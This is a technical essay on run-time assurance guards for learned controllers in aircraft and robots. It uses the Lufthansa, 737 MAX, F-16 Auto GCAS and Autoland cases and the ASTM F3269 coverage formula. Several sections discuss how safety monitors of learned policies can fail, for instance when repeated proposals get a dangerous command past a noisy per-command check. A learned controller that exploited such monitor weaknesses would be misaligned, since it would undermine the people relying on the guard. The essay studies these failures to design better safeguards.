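The computers compared each vane with the average of all three and rejected any that differed too much. Because the two frozen vanes roughly agreed, the computers rejected the third, which was working. The airline's technicians, exchanging text messages with the crew, first suggested turning off the third unit if necessary, but doing so changed nothing. They later worked out that the other two vanes might have frozen. About 55 minutes after the upset, the crew turned off the second unit. This put the aircraft into alternate law, which removed the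 protection and let the captain release the stick. The aircraft landed safely and nobody was hurt.

Calculating the angle of attack from the aircraft's pitch and flight path could have shown which vanes were wrong. With wings level and in still air, angle of attack equals the pitch angle minus the flight-path angle. If the aircraft was flying at roughly 220 m/s, its descent of 4,000 feet a minute (about 20 m/s) put its path about 5.3 degrees below horizontal. With the nose 3.5 degrees down, the angle of attack was therefore about −3.5 + 5.3 = 1.8 degrees, well below the 4.5 degrees the frozen vanes indicated.

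An updraught of 5 m/s would shift the estimate by about 1.3 degrees, so a designer would have to tolerate errors of that size or accept false alarms.

Voting protects against independent faults, but these faults had a common cause. To use invented figures, suppose each vane fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent. The chance that two of the three fail in the same hour is about 3 × (10⁻⁴)² = 3 × 10⁻⁸. If one failure in a hundred came from something that affects two vanes together, such as freezing rain, that chance would be about 10⁻⁶, more than thirty times higher. The pattern is general, and adding more identical vanes would help little.

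EASA (2012) had already described an A330 on which all the angle-of-attack sensors jammed during a climb and triggered the same protection. After the Lufthansa flight, Airbus told crews to turn off two of the three air data units in this condition, and EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day. EASA (2015) explained that in the worst case even pulling the stick fully back could not stop the nose-down command.

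The permanent fix took longer. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) required new software that detected blocked vanes better. It gave airlines 36 months to upgrade the A320 model, although a pilots' union had asked for 24, the limit set for the other models. Some US aircraft could therefore fly without the latest software until 2022, more than seven years after the incident.

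### The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. According to AirlineRatings, it extended an existing function called speed trim, and Boeing designed it to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s when the nose was too high. When the measured angle of attack was too large, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

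MCAS differed from Airbus flight-envelope protection, which limits what the pilot can command. A 737 pilot moves the elevators through cables, and MCAS did not limit that control. It automatically moved a different surface, and could do so again after the pilot had counteracted it.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018 that sensor gave a false reading on Lion Air Flight 610, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people (Los Angeles Times, 2019). Indonesian investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such a malfunction, and they also blamed inadequate training and poor maintenance. Five months later, a similar malfunction caused a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people (HeraldNet, *Lion Air crash report points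 to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*), and authorities grounded the fleet.

Boeing had classified an MCAS malfunction as "major". AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' finding that this classification was based on wrong assumptions about the crew. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would react within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer. Boeing also had not considered repeated false activations.

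A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design with one sensor, because no single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe.

The FAA (2020) listed three safety issues with MCAS: its reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands after the function reset itself, and its authority over the stabiliser. Boeing's changes addressed all three. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX* reports that MCAS now ignores the sensors if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees and may push the nose down only once in each high-angle event. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* adds that Boeing also capped its total authority, and that the sensor readings are now compared after the flight-control computers process them, so the comparison also catches processing errors.

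Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is right. Boeing could accept this because, as Leeham News notes, the aircraft doesn't need MCAS to fly, so the software can switch it off. Switching off a guard the aircraft relies on is harder to accept. Air France Flight 447 showed that removing a protection when the data are bad can also be dangerous.

### The guard as a source of accidents

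In all three cases, software meant to add safety pushed the nose down while the aircraft was flying normally. The FAA described the Lufthansa pitch-down as "per design". Development assurance is good at showing that software meets its requirements, but here the requirements didn't cover the sensor fault. Building the software to a higher assurance level would not necessarily have revealed the omission.

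Correct sensors don't remove all the danger. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 cruising in smooth air over the Gulf of Mexico suddenly pitched down. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes US accident records, lists 22 minor injuries and an altitude loss of about 100 feet. Airbus found that one of the elevator and aileron computers was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* (2025). ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025) explains that intense radiation may corrupt data the flight controls depend on. From 30 November, EASA required airlines to fix affected aircraft before their next flight. The investigators' factual record lists the software design only as a possible contributing factor, so the cause was not yet settled.

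The assurance level that F3269 recommends for the guarding parts depends on the harm a failed complex function could do, which leaves out the harm the guard could do by acting when it shouldn't. Suppose a learned function on an airliner only adjusts cruise speed to save fuel, so its failure is minor, but the recovery function can pitch the aircraft down. Read literally, the recommendation would allow a level D guard that could injure everyone in the cabin. The safety assessment of the whole aircraft should catch this, but a developer who looked only at the complex function would miss it.

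A better approach is to assume that any sensor may give any reading, then work out the worst thing the guard could do. The designer can reduce that harm by limiting how far the guard moves the controls and how often it acts, as Boeing did with MCAS. Someone must also be able to turn the guard off. The Lufthansa crew needed almost an hour, with help from the ground, to find the right switch, and a drone with nobody on board might not have that long.

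The packing arm is in a better position, since the only action its guard can take is to stop it. The dangerous sensor error for the arm is a failure to detect a nearby worker.

### What a robot's safety system can measure

Measuring the arm itself is fairly easy. An encoder on each joint measures its angle, and the safety controller combines the six angles with the lengths of the arm's segments to calculate where the gripper is. A 0.1-degree measurement error at the base shifts the calculated position of a gripper one metre away by less than 2 millimetres. Safety-rated arms commonly measure each joint through two channels and stop if the channels disagree. Two measurements are enough, as with the revised MCAS, because the system can safely shut down without knowing which is wrong.

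Detecting people is much harder. The usual certified device is a safety laser scanner, which sweeps a beam across a flat plane and signals when something enters a zone an engineer has defined. A scanner mounted near the floor detects the packing worker's legs but not a hand reaching over the bench. The distance C in the separation formula allows for that reach. Manufacturers also sell certified 3D cameras and radar that cover a volume instead of a plane.

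These devices generally detect that something is present and how close it is, but not whether it is a worker or a trolley, or whether a hand is inside the box. This limits their use at a packing bench, where the space around the arm is normally full of boxes and goods. If the scanner zone covers the bench, the arm will keep stopping for cardboard, but if the zone leaves the bench out, the scanner won't detect the worker's hands.

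A neural network could find the hands in camera images. Under F3269 its output would be unassured data, so the input manager would have to check it. Conditioning can reject a hand position outside the room, and a consistency check can reject a hand that jumps two metres between images. But the checks ASTM describes don't suit the main danger, which is that the network misses a hand altogether, because then there is no value to check.

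Cross-checking against other sensors helps somewhat. If a certified device detects an object near the arm and the network does not, the safety controller can stop the arm. F3269 also allows several poor sensors to vote, so a manufacturer might propose three networks. But if developers trained all three on similar images, the networks would tend to miss the same hands, such as hands in dark gloves, and the vote would fail as it did with the frozen vanes.

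### Monitoring when part of the state is hidden

Some facts that matter to safety may not be measured at all. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) sets out what any monitor can achieve then. The paper is a draft and contains proofs rather than experiments, but the argument is short enough to check by hand.

Suppose the arm wants to reach into a box. This is safe if the box is empty and unsafe if the worker's hand is inside, behind a cardboard flap. Three numbers describe the monitor's situation:

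- α is the chance that the monitor lets the arm in when the hand is there.
- β is the chance that it keeps the arm out when the box is empty.
- δ measures how well the sensor data distinguish the two cases, from 0 (the data look the same) to 1 (they always differ).

If the box is empty, the monitor lets the arm in with probability 1 − β. When the hand is there, the data can change that probability by at most δ, so the probability α that the monitor lets the arm in is at least 1 − β − δ. Therefore α + β + δ must be at least 1. If the factory wants the arm to get into an empty box 95% of the time, β is 0.05 and α is at least 0.95 − δ.

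| How well the data distinguish the cases (δ) | Least chance of letting the arm in with the hand there (α) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.9 | 5% |
| 0.95 or more | This rule sets no minimum |

No algorithm, learned or not, can get around this limit. Taking more measurements helps only if each one contains some information. Wan and colleagues show that, with independent, normally distributed errors, δ is at most s√T/2, where T is the number of measurements and s is the difference between the two cases, measured in standard deviations of the noise. If s is 0.1, a hundred camera images raise the limit on δ from 0.05 to 0.5. Collecting them at 30 images a second takes more than three seconds, long enough for the worker to have moved his hand. If the flap hides the hand completely, s is 0 and no number of images will help.

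The arm can still work safely without relying on a guess by the monitor. The manufacturer can redesign the bench so that the worker cannot reach into a box while the arm can, which removes the unsafe case. Or the monitor can allow only movements that are safe in both cases, such as working outside the box. If there are none, the arm has to stop. Better sensors let the arm do more under the same safety rule because they rule out more possibilities.

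Noisy measurements cause a separate problem when the monitor checks each proposed command on its own. Suppose it wrongly approves 5% of dangerous commands. Learned policies often propose several movements, or try again after a rejection. If ten proposals are all dangerous and the errors are independent, the chance that the monitor approves at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With fifty proposals it is 92%. This can happen even if the policy isn't malicious, because every attempt is another chance for the monitor to make a mistake. Retrying would make no difference if the errors always occurred together, but a designer could hardly rely on that.

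Wan and colleagues recommend that the monitor first work out, from the measurements alone, which commands are safe in every state consistent with those measurements. It then accepts only those commands, so retrying does not help the policy. The packing arm's separation formula works similarly, since it assumes the worst measurement errors and sets a speed limit regardless of what the policy requests. The remaining risks are that the true state lies outside the estimated range or that the safety argument made at design time contains an error.

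The safety controller must estimate 13 quantities for the packing arm: six joint angles, six joint speeds and the distance to the worker. If it has a 95% range for each and the errors are independent, the chance that all 13 ranges contain the true values is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. To be 95% sure of all of them together, the designer needs a range of about 99.6% for each.

The range must also hold for whatever policy the arm runs. Engineers might measure how often a camera system loses track of the worker's hands while the arm packs in its usual way. If a retrained policy then lifted the boxes higher and blocked the camera more often, the measured error rate would be too low, even though nobody had changed the safety system. Every policy update would therefore need a new check of the camera's error rate, unless the designer had allowed for the worst view that any arm movement could cause.

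Learned perception can still be useful if it only adds restrictions. Wan and colleagues point out that a monitor may safely narrow its own list of permitted commands using suggestions from an unverified source. On the packing arm, a network that recognises a hand near the box could slow or stop the arm, and its mistakes would only delay the work. It would be dangerous to let the arm skip a check whenever the network is confident that nobody is there.

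## The recovery function: pulling up, landing, stopping

Even with good sensors and a well-placed threshold, a monitor only decides when to take control away. The recovery function then has to keep the machine safe, often with very little time. In the 30-degree dive, it takes over with about 400 metres left and has one attempt.

F3269 requires a recovery function to be always ready, use only checked data and keep the system within predefined bounds. It also recommends, but does not require, that the recovery function bring the system back inside the trigger threshold so that the complex function can resume, because returning control is sometimes impossible or undesirable. The 2017 edition advised designers to keep the recovery's commands as simple as practicable. The 2021 edition dropped this advice, which is a pity because a simple recovery is easier to verify and predict.

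### The F-16's automatic pull-up

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. In a fighter, hard turns can make a pilot black out, and a pilot who is concentrating on a target or has lost track of which way is up may not notice the ground approaching. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The company developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) to prevent these crashes. In F3269's terms, the pilot is the complex function.

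The recovery always rolls the wings level and then pulls up at 5 g. The software continuously predicts where that manoeuvre would take the aircraft if it began now, using the aircraft's position, its known performance and a stored map of the terrain. If the predicted path would only just clear the ground, the system takes over until the aircraft is heading clear of nearby terrain.

The system needs a map of the terrain ahead because height above the ground is not enough. Suppose an F-16 flies level at 250 m/s toward a ridge that rises 300 metres above it. With the 1.5-second delay and 5 g pull used earlier for the dive, it must begin the recovery about 1,300 metres, or 5.2 seconds, before the ridge. An instrument pointing straight down might still show plenty of height then. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, which would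 be nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. That is the developer's own figure, and it presumably depends on an accurate map, which won't include a crane put up last week.

The developers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions. Hobbs and Li (2023) report in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* that the system checks its hardware and software before it allows a manoeuvre request. They also recommend a response the pilot can understand, which favours one familiar manoeuvre over a more sophisticated one that varies with the terrain.

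"Do no harm" implies that when a recovery system's data may be wrong, the system should leave the controls alone. That makes sense on an F-16, because the pilot is then no worse off than without the system. It would be a poor rule for a system backing up a learned controller, because doing nothing would leave the aircraft under the control of a function that nobody has shown to be safe.

The F-16 also gives the pilot an override. This breaks F3269's rule that only the monitor can set the switch, unless the designer counts the pilot's button as an input to the monitor. The override helps a pilot who can see that the pull-up is a mistake, but it also lets a disoriented pilot cancel a pull-up he needs. A neural network should not be able to override the recovery, since nobody could tell when an override was justified.

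Research on the system took nearly three decades. Flight tests on an F-16D ran from 2009 to autumn 2010 and included 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, which runs the US Air Force's fighter units. If the test dives resembled real emergencies, this record supports a failure rate of at most 0.18% at 95% confidence. But test pilots set up their dives deliberately, so real emergencies are probably more varied.

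The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s with digital flight-control computers in late 2014, and more than 600 aircraft had it by 2016. In one early save, on 5 May 2016, a student pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training flight, and the system rolled the aircraft upright and began to pull up. According to Lockheed Martin, he woke during the recovery and pulled harder himself. (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* tells how he later met the engineers and test pilots.) The aircraft therefore seems to combine the pilot's pull with its own, whereas F3269's switch passes on the output of exactly one source.

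Hobbs and Li count 13 pilots saved in 12 F-16s by 2023, and Lockheed Martin gives the same count on an undated page. Each save is a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept when the pilot was unconscious but harder to settle when he might have pulled up a second later.

There is much less evidence about nuisance activations. None of these accounts gives a rate of needless pull-ups in service, and the test flights can't supply one, because engineers would have to count false alarms over thousands of hours of ordinary flying. The saves are indirect evidence that pilots tolerate the system, since it must have been switched on each time, and later purchases also suggest this. The F-35 has carried it since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in 2026 that the Navy will begin installing it on its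 Super Hornets and Growlers. Host reports in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* that the F-35 version prompts the pilot first and takes control only if the pilot doesn't respond.

The F-16 system made 12 saves in about nine years across 600 aircraft, or roughly one per 400 aircraft-years. A learned controller might need rescuing every week. The test pull-ups are better evidence for that use than the service record because they show the recovery working many times in a row.

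### An automatic landing

A pull-up alone cannot save a pilot who stays unconscious, because the aircraft still has to land. Garmin Autoland can land a small aeroplane in this situation. Anyone aboard can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start automatically. It then picks an airport, flies there, communicates with air traffic control and the passengers, lands and shuts down the engine.

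Garmin Autoland first received certification in May 2020 and is now available on more than 15 aircraft models (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). The FAA approves it model by model. On 30 September 2026, Epic announced its approval for the E1000 AX, a single-engine turboprop with activation buttons in several parts of the cabin (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Certifies Garmin Autoland for Epic E1000 AX*).

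Autoland's only recorded use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air 200 with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure over Colorado, and Autoland started automatically. *За първи път автопилот самостоятелно приземи самолет*, a report by the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT, quotes the operator's chief executive on what followed. The pilots put on their oxygen masks and chose to leave the system on, ready to take over if it went wrong. Autoland weighed each airport's distance against its runway length, announced that it was 19 minutes away, and landed near Denver.

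According to Dir.bg's *Автопилот за пръв път приземи самолет без човешка намеса*, the automatic radio message reported that the crew were incapacitated, which the operator later denied. Autoland could measure the loss of pressure but not the state of the pilots. By a strict count this was a false alarm, but acting early was sensible because thin air impairs a pilot's judgement before he notices anything wrong. A message reporting only the measured loss of cabin pressure would not have misled anyone.

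Autoland can start early because a needless activation leads to a diversion and the pilots can take back control. Auto GCAS has to wait longer, since a needless 5 g pull-up may ruin a mission or hurt someone.

The system also shows that a capable recovery function can be certified. It does much of what a pilot does, but under easier conditions. It has no schedule to keep, air traffic controllers can move other aircraft out of its way, and it can choose a long runway. It needs an airport within reach, so its availability varies along the route.

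One successful landing is weak evidence of reliability. Even a system that failed 95% of the time would have a 5% chance of succeeding on its first try. Confidence in Autoland has to come from the testing and analysis behind its approval.

### Ending the flight inside a geofence

ALAADy, the German Aerospace Center's cargo drone, uses a much cruder recovery. If it crosses its geofence, a boundary stored as map coordinates, the RTA system ends the flight before the aircraft can reach a populated area. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that a designer could limit other properties in the same way, such as the flight's height, speed or duration.

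An aircraft doesn't come down where the monitor gives the order. In this design the fence is the trigger threshold and the edge of the populated area is the predefined bound. The gap between them has to be at least as wide as the distance the aircraft can still travel. For an invented drone at 100 metres, flying at 20 m/s, that distance depends on how the designer brings it down:

| Method | Assumption | Distance travelled |
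|---|---|---|
| Cut the engine and fall | No air resistance | 90 m |
| Open a parachute | Sinks at 5 m/s in a 10 m/s wind | 200 m |
| Cut the engine and glide | 8 m forward for each metre of height | 800 m |

The parachute is gentler than a free fall on the drone and anyone underneath, but it needs more than twice the gap. A glide needs so much room that the drone could lose the use of most of a small operating area.

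Termination is easy to keep available because it needs very little equipment. A relay that cuts the engine can work even after the autopilot has failed. The designer can also wire it to operate when the monitor itself loses power or position data. But a false alarm may destroy the drone and its cargo, and there is no way to hand control back afterward.

Designers can reduce that drawback by having the aircraft try gentler recoveries first. A drone might turn back, then circle, then land, and cut its engine only when nothing else works. F3269 allows for this by ranking recovery functions. A recovery counts as available only if it is working and applicable to the situation. For example, cutting the engine over a crowded street would still work but would not be applicable.

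### Stopping an arm

A protective stop on a robot arm is about as simple as flight termination, but the arm survives and can go back to work. The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three kinds of machine stop by what happens to the motors' power.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The safety circuit cuts power to the motors at once, and brakes or friction stop the machine | Off |
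| 1 | The motors slow the machine under control, then the safety circuit cuts the power | Off |
| 2 | The motors slow the machine under control and hold it still | On |

On most industrial arms, springs press a brake onto each joint, and an electromagnet holds the brake open while the arm is running. A power cut therefore closes the brakes, so a category 0 stop works even when the electronics have failed. But the joints slow at different rates, so the gripper may leave its planned path. A category 1 stop can keep the gripper on the path, but it relies on the drives working for a moment longer.

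A category 2 stop suits the packing arm when the worker reaches into its space dozens of times an hour, because the arm can restart immediately and the brakes don't wear. The safety controller then has to check that the arm stays still and cut the power if it moves. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, so that pressing the button ends with the motors unpowered.

For an arm bolted to a bench, a category 0 stop meets all of F3269's requirements for a recovery. The brake springs are always ready and don't depend on data that could be wrong. Once stopped, the arm can't exceed its speed limit and stays roughly in place. The policy can take over again once the worker has stepped back.

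Many learned policies plan several movements ahead. If the worker moves the box during a stop and the policy then resumes its old plan, the arm will reach for where the box used to be. Before handing control back, the control software should discard any queued movements so that the policy plans again from new camera images.

### When stopping is the wrong recovery

A stop removes the energy that a robot's motors supply, but it doesn't counter gravity, remove heat or release a squeezed hand. Robots working near people have to deal with all three.

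Suppose the packing arm has pressed the worker's hand against the bench when the safety controller stops it and the brakes lock it in place. If the hand is compressed by 4 millimetres and resists with 75 newtons per millimetre, the arm keeps pressing with 300 newtons, about the weight of a 30-kilogram load, until somebody frees him. It does this while satisfying every limit on speed and position. The right recovery is to back off a few millimetres along the path the arm came in on, or to let the joints go slack so that he can push the arm away. Slack joints are dangerous, however, if the arm is heavy and above him.

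A robot that lifts a patient out of bed has the opposite problem, because it must not let go. Spring brakes would hold the patient in the air after a power cut, but she can't stay there for an hour. The recovery has to lower her slowly onto something that will support her. That takes stored energy or a mechanical release, and a reliable way to check that the bed is still underneath.

Stopping can itself do harm, for example when a robot arm is carrying a pan of hot oil. If the pan slows down at 3.33 m/s², the packing arm's braking rate, the oil tends toward a tilt of about 19 degrees. In a pan 28 centimetres across, it would climb nearly 5 centimetres up the front wall, and sloshing could take it higher. The arm usually makes a protective stop because a person is close, so the oil may well spill toward that person. Even if the arm stops smoothly, oil left over a flame keeps heating and may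 catch fire. A good recovery would brake gently and set the pan on a cool surface, and the safety system would also turn off the burner.

Each of these recoveries depends on knowing what the robot is holding or touching, which an ordinary safety controller does not measure. A manufacturer who wants to keep the simple stop can instead restrict the task, for example by using grippers too weak to crush a hand or giving the robot pans with lids.

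### Robots that need power to stay upright

A two-legged robot balances by constantly moving its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall. A humanoid 1.7 metres tall with locked joints would fall roughly like a rigid rod pivoting at its feet. If it leans 5 degrees when the joints lock, it hits the floor about 1.2 seconds later, with its head moving at about 7 m/s. A person walking toward it at 1.6 m/s covers about 2 metres in that time. Adding the robot's height gives a safe distance of about 3.7 metres, compared with 1.09 metres for the packing arm, before any allowance for sensor errors. If the joints went slack instead, the robot would crumple and land nearer its feet.

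A category 1 stop looks better, since the robot could kneel or sit before the power goes off. In a category 2 stop it would stay standing. Both need a working balance controller until the robot is stable. On many new robots that controller is itself a learned policy, so the stop would depend on the function that the guard is meant to contain.

To avoid this, the developer has to build and certify a separate balance controller for recoveries. It could be simpler than the learned one, because it only has to bring the robot to a standstill and lower it to the ground. However, it has to take over from whatever posture the learned policy leaves the robot in, perhaps mid-stride with a heavy box in its arms. The monitor therefore has to switch while the backup can still recover the robot's balance, and for a walking robot that time may be short. If the robot can no longer avoid falling, it can still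 crouch to make the fall less harmful. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass falls from 0.5 metres instead of 0.9 has to absorb about 340 joules instead of 620.

Manufacturers can also avoid the problem with hardware. A humanoid upper body on a broad wheeled base stays upright when the power fails, so a normal protective stop works, but the robot can't handle stairs or rough ground.

Existing safety standards do not cover balancing robots in industry. In the proposal for a new standard, BSI, the British standards body, lists the gaps. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes balancing robots. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial sites.

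The new standard, ISO 25785-1, applies to industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and that, in ISO's words, "could become unstable in the absence of power". These include humanoids, four-legged robots and balancing robots on wheels. Carole Franklin of A3, the American automation trade association, told a conference that the industry had trouble agreeing on what a humanoid is, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. The standard avoids that argument by grouping robots by whether they fall without power, which also determines whether an ordinary stop will work.

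ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft, an early version that national standards bodies comment on. Franklin gave May 2028 as the target for publication. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European version that began in January 2026. A second part, on integrating these robots into particular workplaces, will follow.

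Until then, manufacturers have to justify their own recoveries. Even then, the standard won't cover some of the hardest cases. It excludes medical robots, so it won't specify how to set down a patient. It also excludes hazards from inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids, and a pan of hot oil would probably count as one.

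## Coverage: which hazards a monitor and a recovery can deal with

A run-time assurance system needs both a monitor to trigger recovery and a recovery function to switch to. F3269 gives a formula for calculating a system's coverage, the conditions in which it has both.

ASTM has the designer start with every condition the larger system could reach, including those it should reach only by accident. For each recovery function, the designer finds the conditions in which engineers can show beforehand that it will keep the system safe. Call these sets R₁, R₂ and so on. For each monitor, the designer finds the conditions in which it will reliably detect misbehaviour, M₁, M₂ and so on. Then

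Coverage = (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …) ∩ (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …).

∪ means combining sets and ∩ means taking what two sets have in common, so a condition is covered if at least one recovery and at least one monitor work in it.

### Coverage along a drone's route

Suppose the cargo drone flies from a depot to a farm. One monitor gets the drone's position from satellites, which requires a clear view of the sky, and another gets it from radio beacons around the depot. The drone can recover by landing, which requires clear ground, or by circling, which requires enough open airspace.

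| Part of the route | Satellite monitor | Beacon monitor | Landing | Circling | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot yard, between tall sheds | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open fields | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep gorge with a flat floor | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Lake | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow corridor over a town | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Farm | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

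The drone has a recovery everywhere except over the town, and a monitor everywhere except in the gorge. It has both in the other four rows, which form three separate pieces of coverage: the yard and fields, the lake, and the farm. ASTM notes that coverage can be disconnected in this way. Because F3269 bars operation outside coverage, the drone is not allowed to fly this route, even though most of it is covered.

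The formula also helps the designer choose a remedy. A beacon in the gorge would connect the lake to the depot. Another monitor over the town would not help, because the drone has no safe manoeuvre there, so the operator would have to build a landing pad or fly around the town.

One weakness of the formula is that it has no term for the hazard. Over the lake, the satellite monitor detects a drone that is leaving its permitted area, and circling keeps the drone inside. The lake therefore counts as covered, although nothing on the drone would detect a light aircraft on a collision course. A careful designer would apply the formula to each hazard separately and fly only where every hazard is covered. ASTM doesn't state that step, but its requirement for bounds that keep the larger system safe seems to imply it.

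### Why flight suits the formula

Many of the worst accidents in flight begin when an aircraft crosses a limit on a few physical quantities. A stall depends mainly on angle of attack and Mach number, structural failure on load and speed, and a crash into a hillside on position, velocity and the shape of the ground. These limits hardly depend on the aircraft's mission. Recoveries are fairly simple too, because an aircraft that levels its wings and climbs will rarely hit anything, though a drone flying between buildings has less room to recover.

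Aviation has hazards that don't fit this pattern. Suppose an air traffic controller clears an airliner to land on the left of two parallel runways and the crew line up with the right one. The speed, bank and rate of descent can all stay normal until the aircraft touches down in front of another one. The crew can recover by climbing away and trying again, but a monitor would have to know which runway the controller assigned, and that information came in a radio call. The monitor could compare the aircraft's position with the runway entered in the flight computer, but if the crew had entered the wrong runway, the two would agree. Shutting down the healthy engine after a fire in the other one is a similar mistake, because the command itself is ordinary.

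Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, measured how badly ordinary guards handle this kind of error. In a driving simulator, they gave a car a mission with checkpoints to visit, areas to avoid and limited fuel. They inserted faulty commands, such as one that skipped a checkpoint, and ran each guard 108 times.

| Guard | Runs in which it detected a mission fault | Missions completed |
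|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% |
| Simplex guard for driving safety | 0% | 44% |
| Mission rules, checked against the current state | 41% | 44% |
| Mission rules, checked several steps ahead | 59% | 73% |

The Simplex guard detected none of the faults because the car was driving safely toward the wrong place. Checking the mission rules against the current state detected many of them, but too late to help. When Tsai and Hariri put a pretrained neural network in command, the success rate was 28% with no guard, 25% with the driving-safety guard and 75% with the guard that looked ahead. They ran each version only 36 times.

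The recovery was weaker than the monitor. In all 30 missions that failed under the best guard, the fallback took over but did not prevent the failure. It kept the car in its lane and slowed it down, which is a sensible response to a traffic hazard but does not take the car back to a checkpoint it has missed. The test also favoured the monitor, because the inserted faults broke the same three kinds of rule that it checked. On a real mission, people would first have to write those rules correctly.

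### The packing arm, hazard by hazard

The packing arm has certified monitors for speed and distance, and its only recovery is a protective stop. Applying the formula to one hazard at a time gives this result:

| Hazard | Certified monitor | Recovery | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving too fast | Yes, joint encoders | Yes, stop | Yes |
| Coming too close to the worker | Yes, scanner | Yes, stop | Yes, except for hands the scanner can't detect |
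| Pressing too hard | No | Partly, since a stop can leave a hand trapped | No |
| Packing the wrong object | No | Yes, stop before the box is sealed | No |
| Dropping a glass | No | No | No |
| Holding a knife towards the worker | No | Partly, since a stopped blade is still sharp | No |

Only the first two hazards have both a monitor and a recovery. A designer who applied the formula once to the whole arm might miss this, because there is a working monitor and a working stop everywhere on the bench.

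Some of the missing pieces are harder to supply than others. Some robot arms already measure the torque in each joint, so a manufacturer could add a force monitor and a recovery that moves the arm back. A barcode reader could detect a wrong object without having to recognise it, if the goods are labelled correctly.

The glass is harder to deal with because, if the gripper lets go 30 centimetres above the bench, the glass lands in about 0.25 seconds, while the arm needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop. A monitor therefore has to detect the problem before the glass slips. *SafeLoop* (2026) does this with a predictor that runs beside an unmodified robot policy and estimates how likely a drop or a collision is and how soon it will happen. The robot then backs up to an earlier state from which it can try again, since stopping alone doesn't let it finish a long task. But both the predictor and the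 policy are learned, so this would not count as coverage under F3269.

The distance rule does not account for the knife. The blade extends the arm, so the rule needs an extra margin for the blade's length. The rule also still lets the arm move at 0.25 m/s half a metre from the worker, which is reasonable for a cardboard box but too fast for a blade pointing at someone's hand.

A robot can do harm while completing its task. *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark that checks for hazards before, during and after a task, found that policies frequently completed tasks while violating safety. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), the robot policy π0.5 completed 62.93% of its runs and disturbed a moving hazard in 65.62%. These figures add up to 128.55%, so it did both in at least 28% of the runs.

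### Tasks that require contact

The distance limit suits the worker because the arm never needs to touch him, but it does need to touch the goods. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) draws an ellipsoid around the gripper and around each obstacle, and adjusts the policy's commands so that the gripper never overlaps an obstacle. If no command achieves this, the robot makes an emergency stop. If a glass counted as an obstacle, the robot could never pick it up, because that means reducing the distance to zero. The designer therefore has to exempt whatever the arm is supposed to handle, and the filter then sets no limit on what the arm does to it. A robot that washes a patient has the same problem, since any minimum distance above zero rules out the task.

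A force limit is a possible substitute, but the right limit depends on the object. To hold an object of mass m between two fingers with friction coefficient μ, each finger must press with at least mg/(2μ). With μ = 0.5, a 0.3-kilogram wine glass needs about 3 newtons and a 3-kilogram bottle about 29. If the glass breaks at 20 newtons, a limit low enough to protect it is too low to hold the bottle, so the monitor needs data on which object the gripper is holding.

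Some contacts are dangerous only in combination. A metal tool that touches one terminal of a battery closes no circuit, but a tool that bridges two terminals can short the battery. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) filters a learned policy with a rule based on the geometry of the workcell, rather than keeping the tool away from every terminal, which would forbid harmless contact. The rule can be simple because an engineer already knows where the terminals are and which objects conduct electricity.

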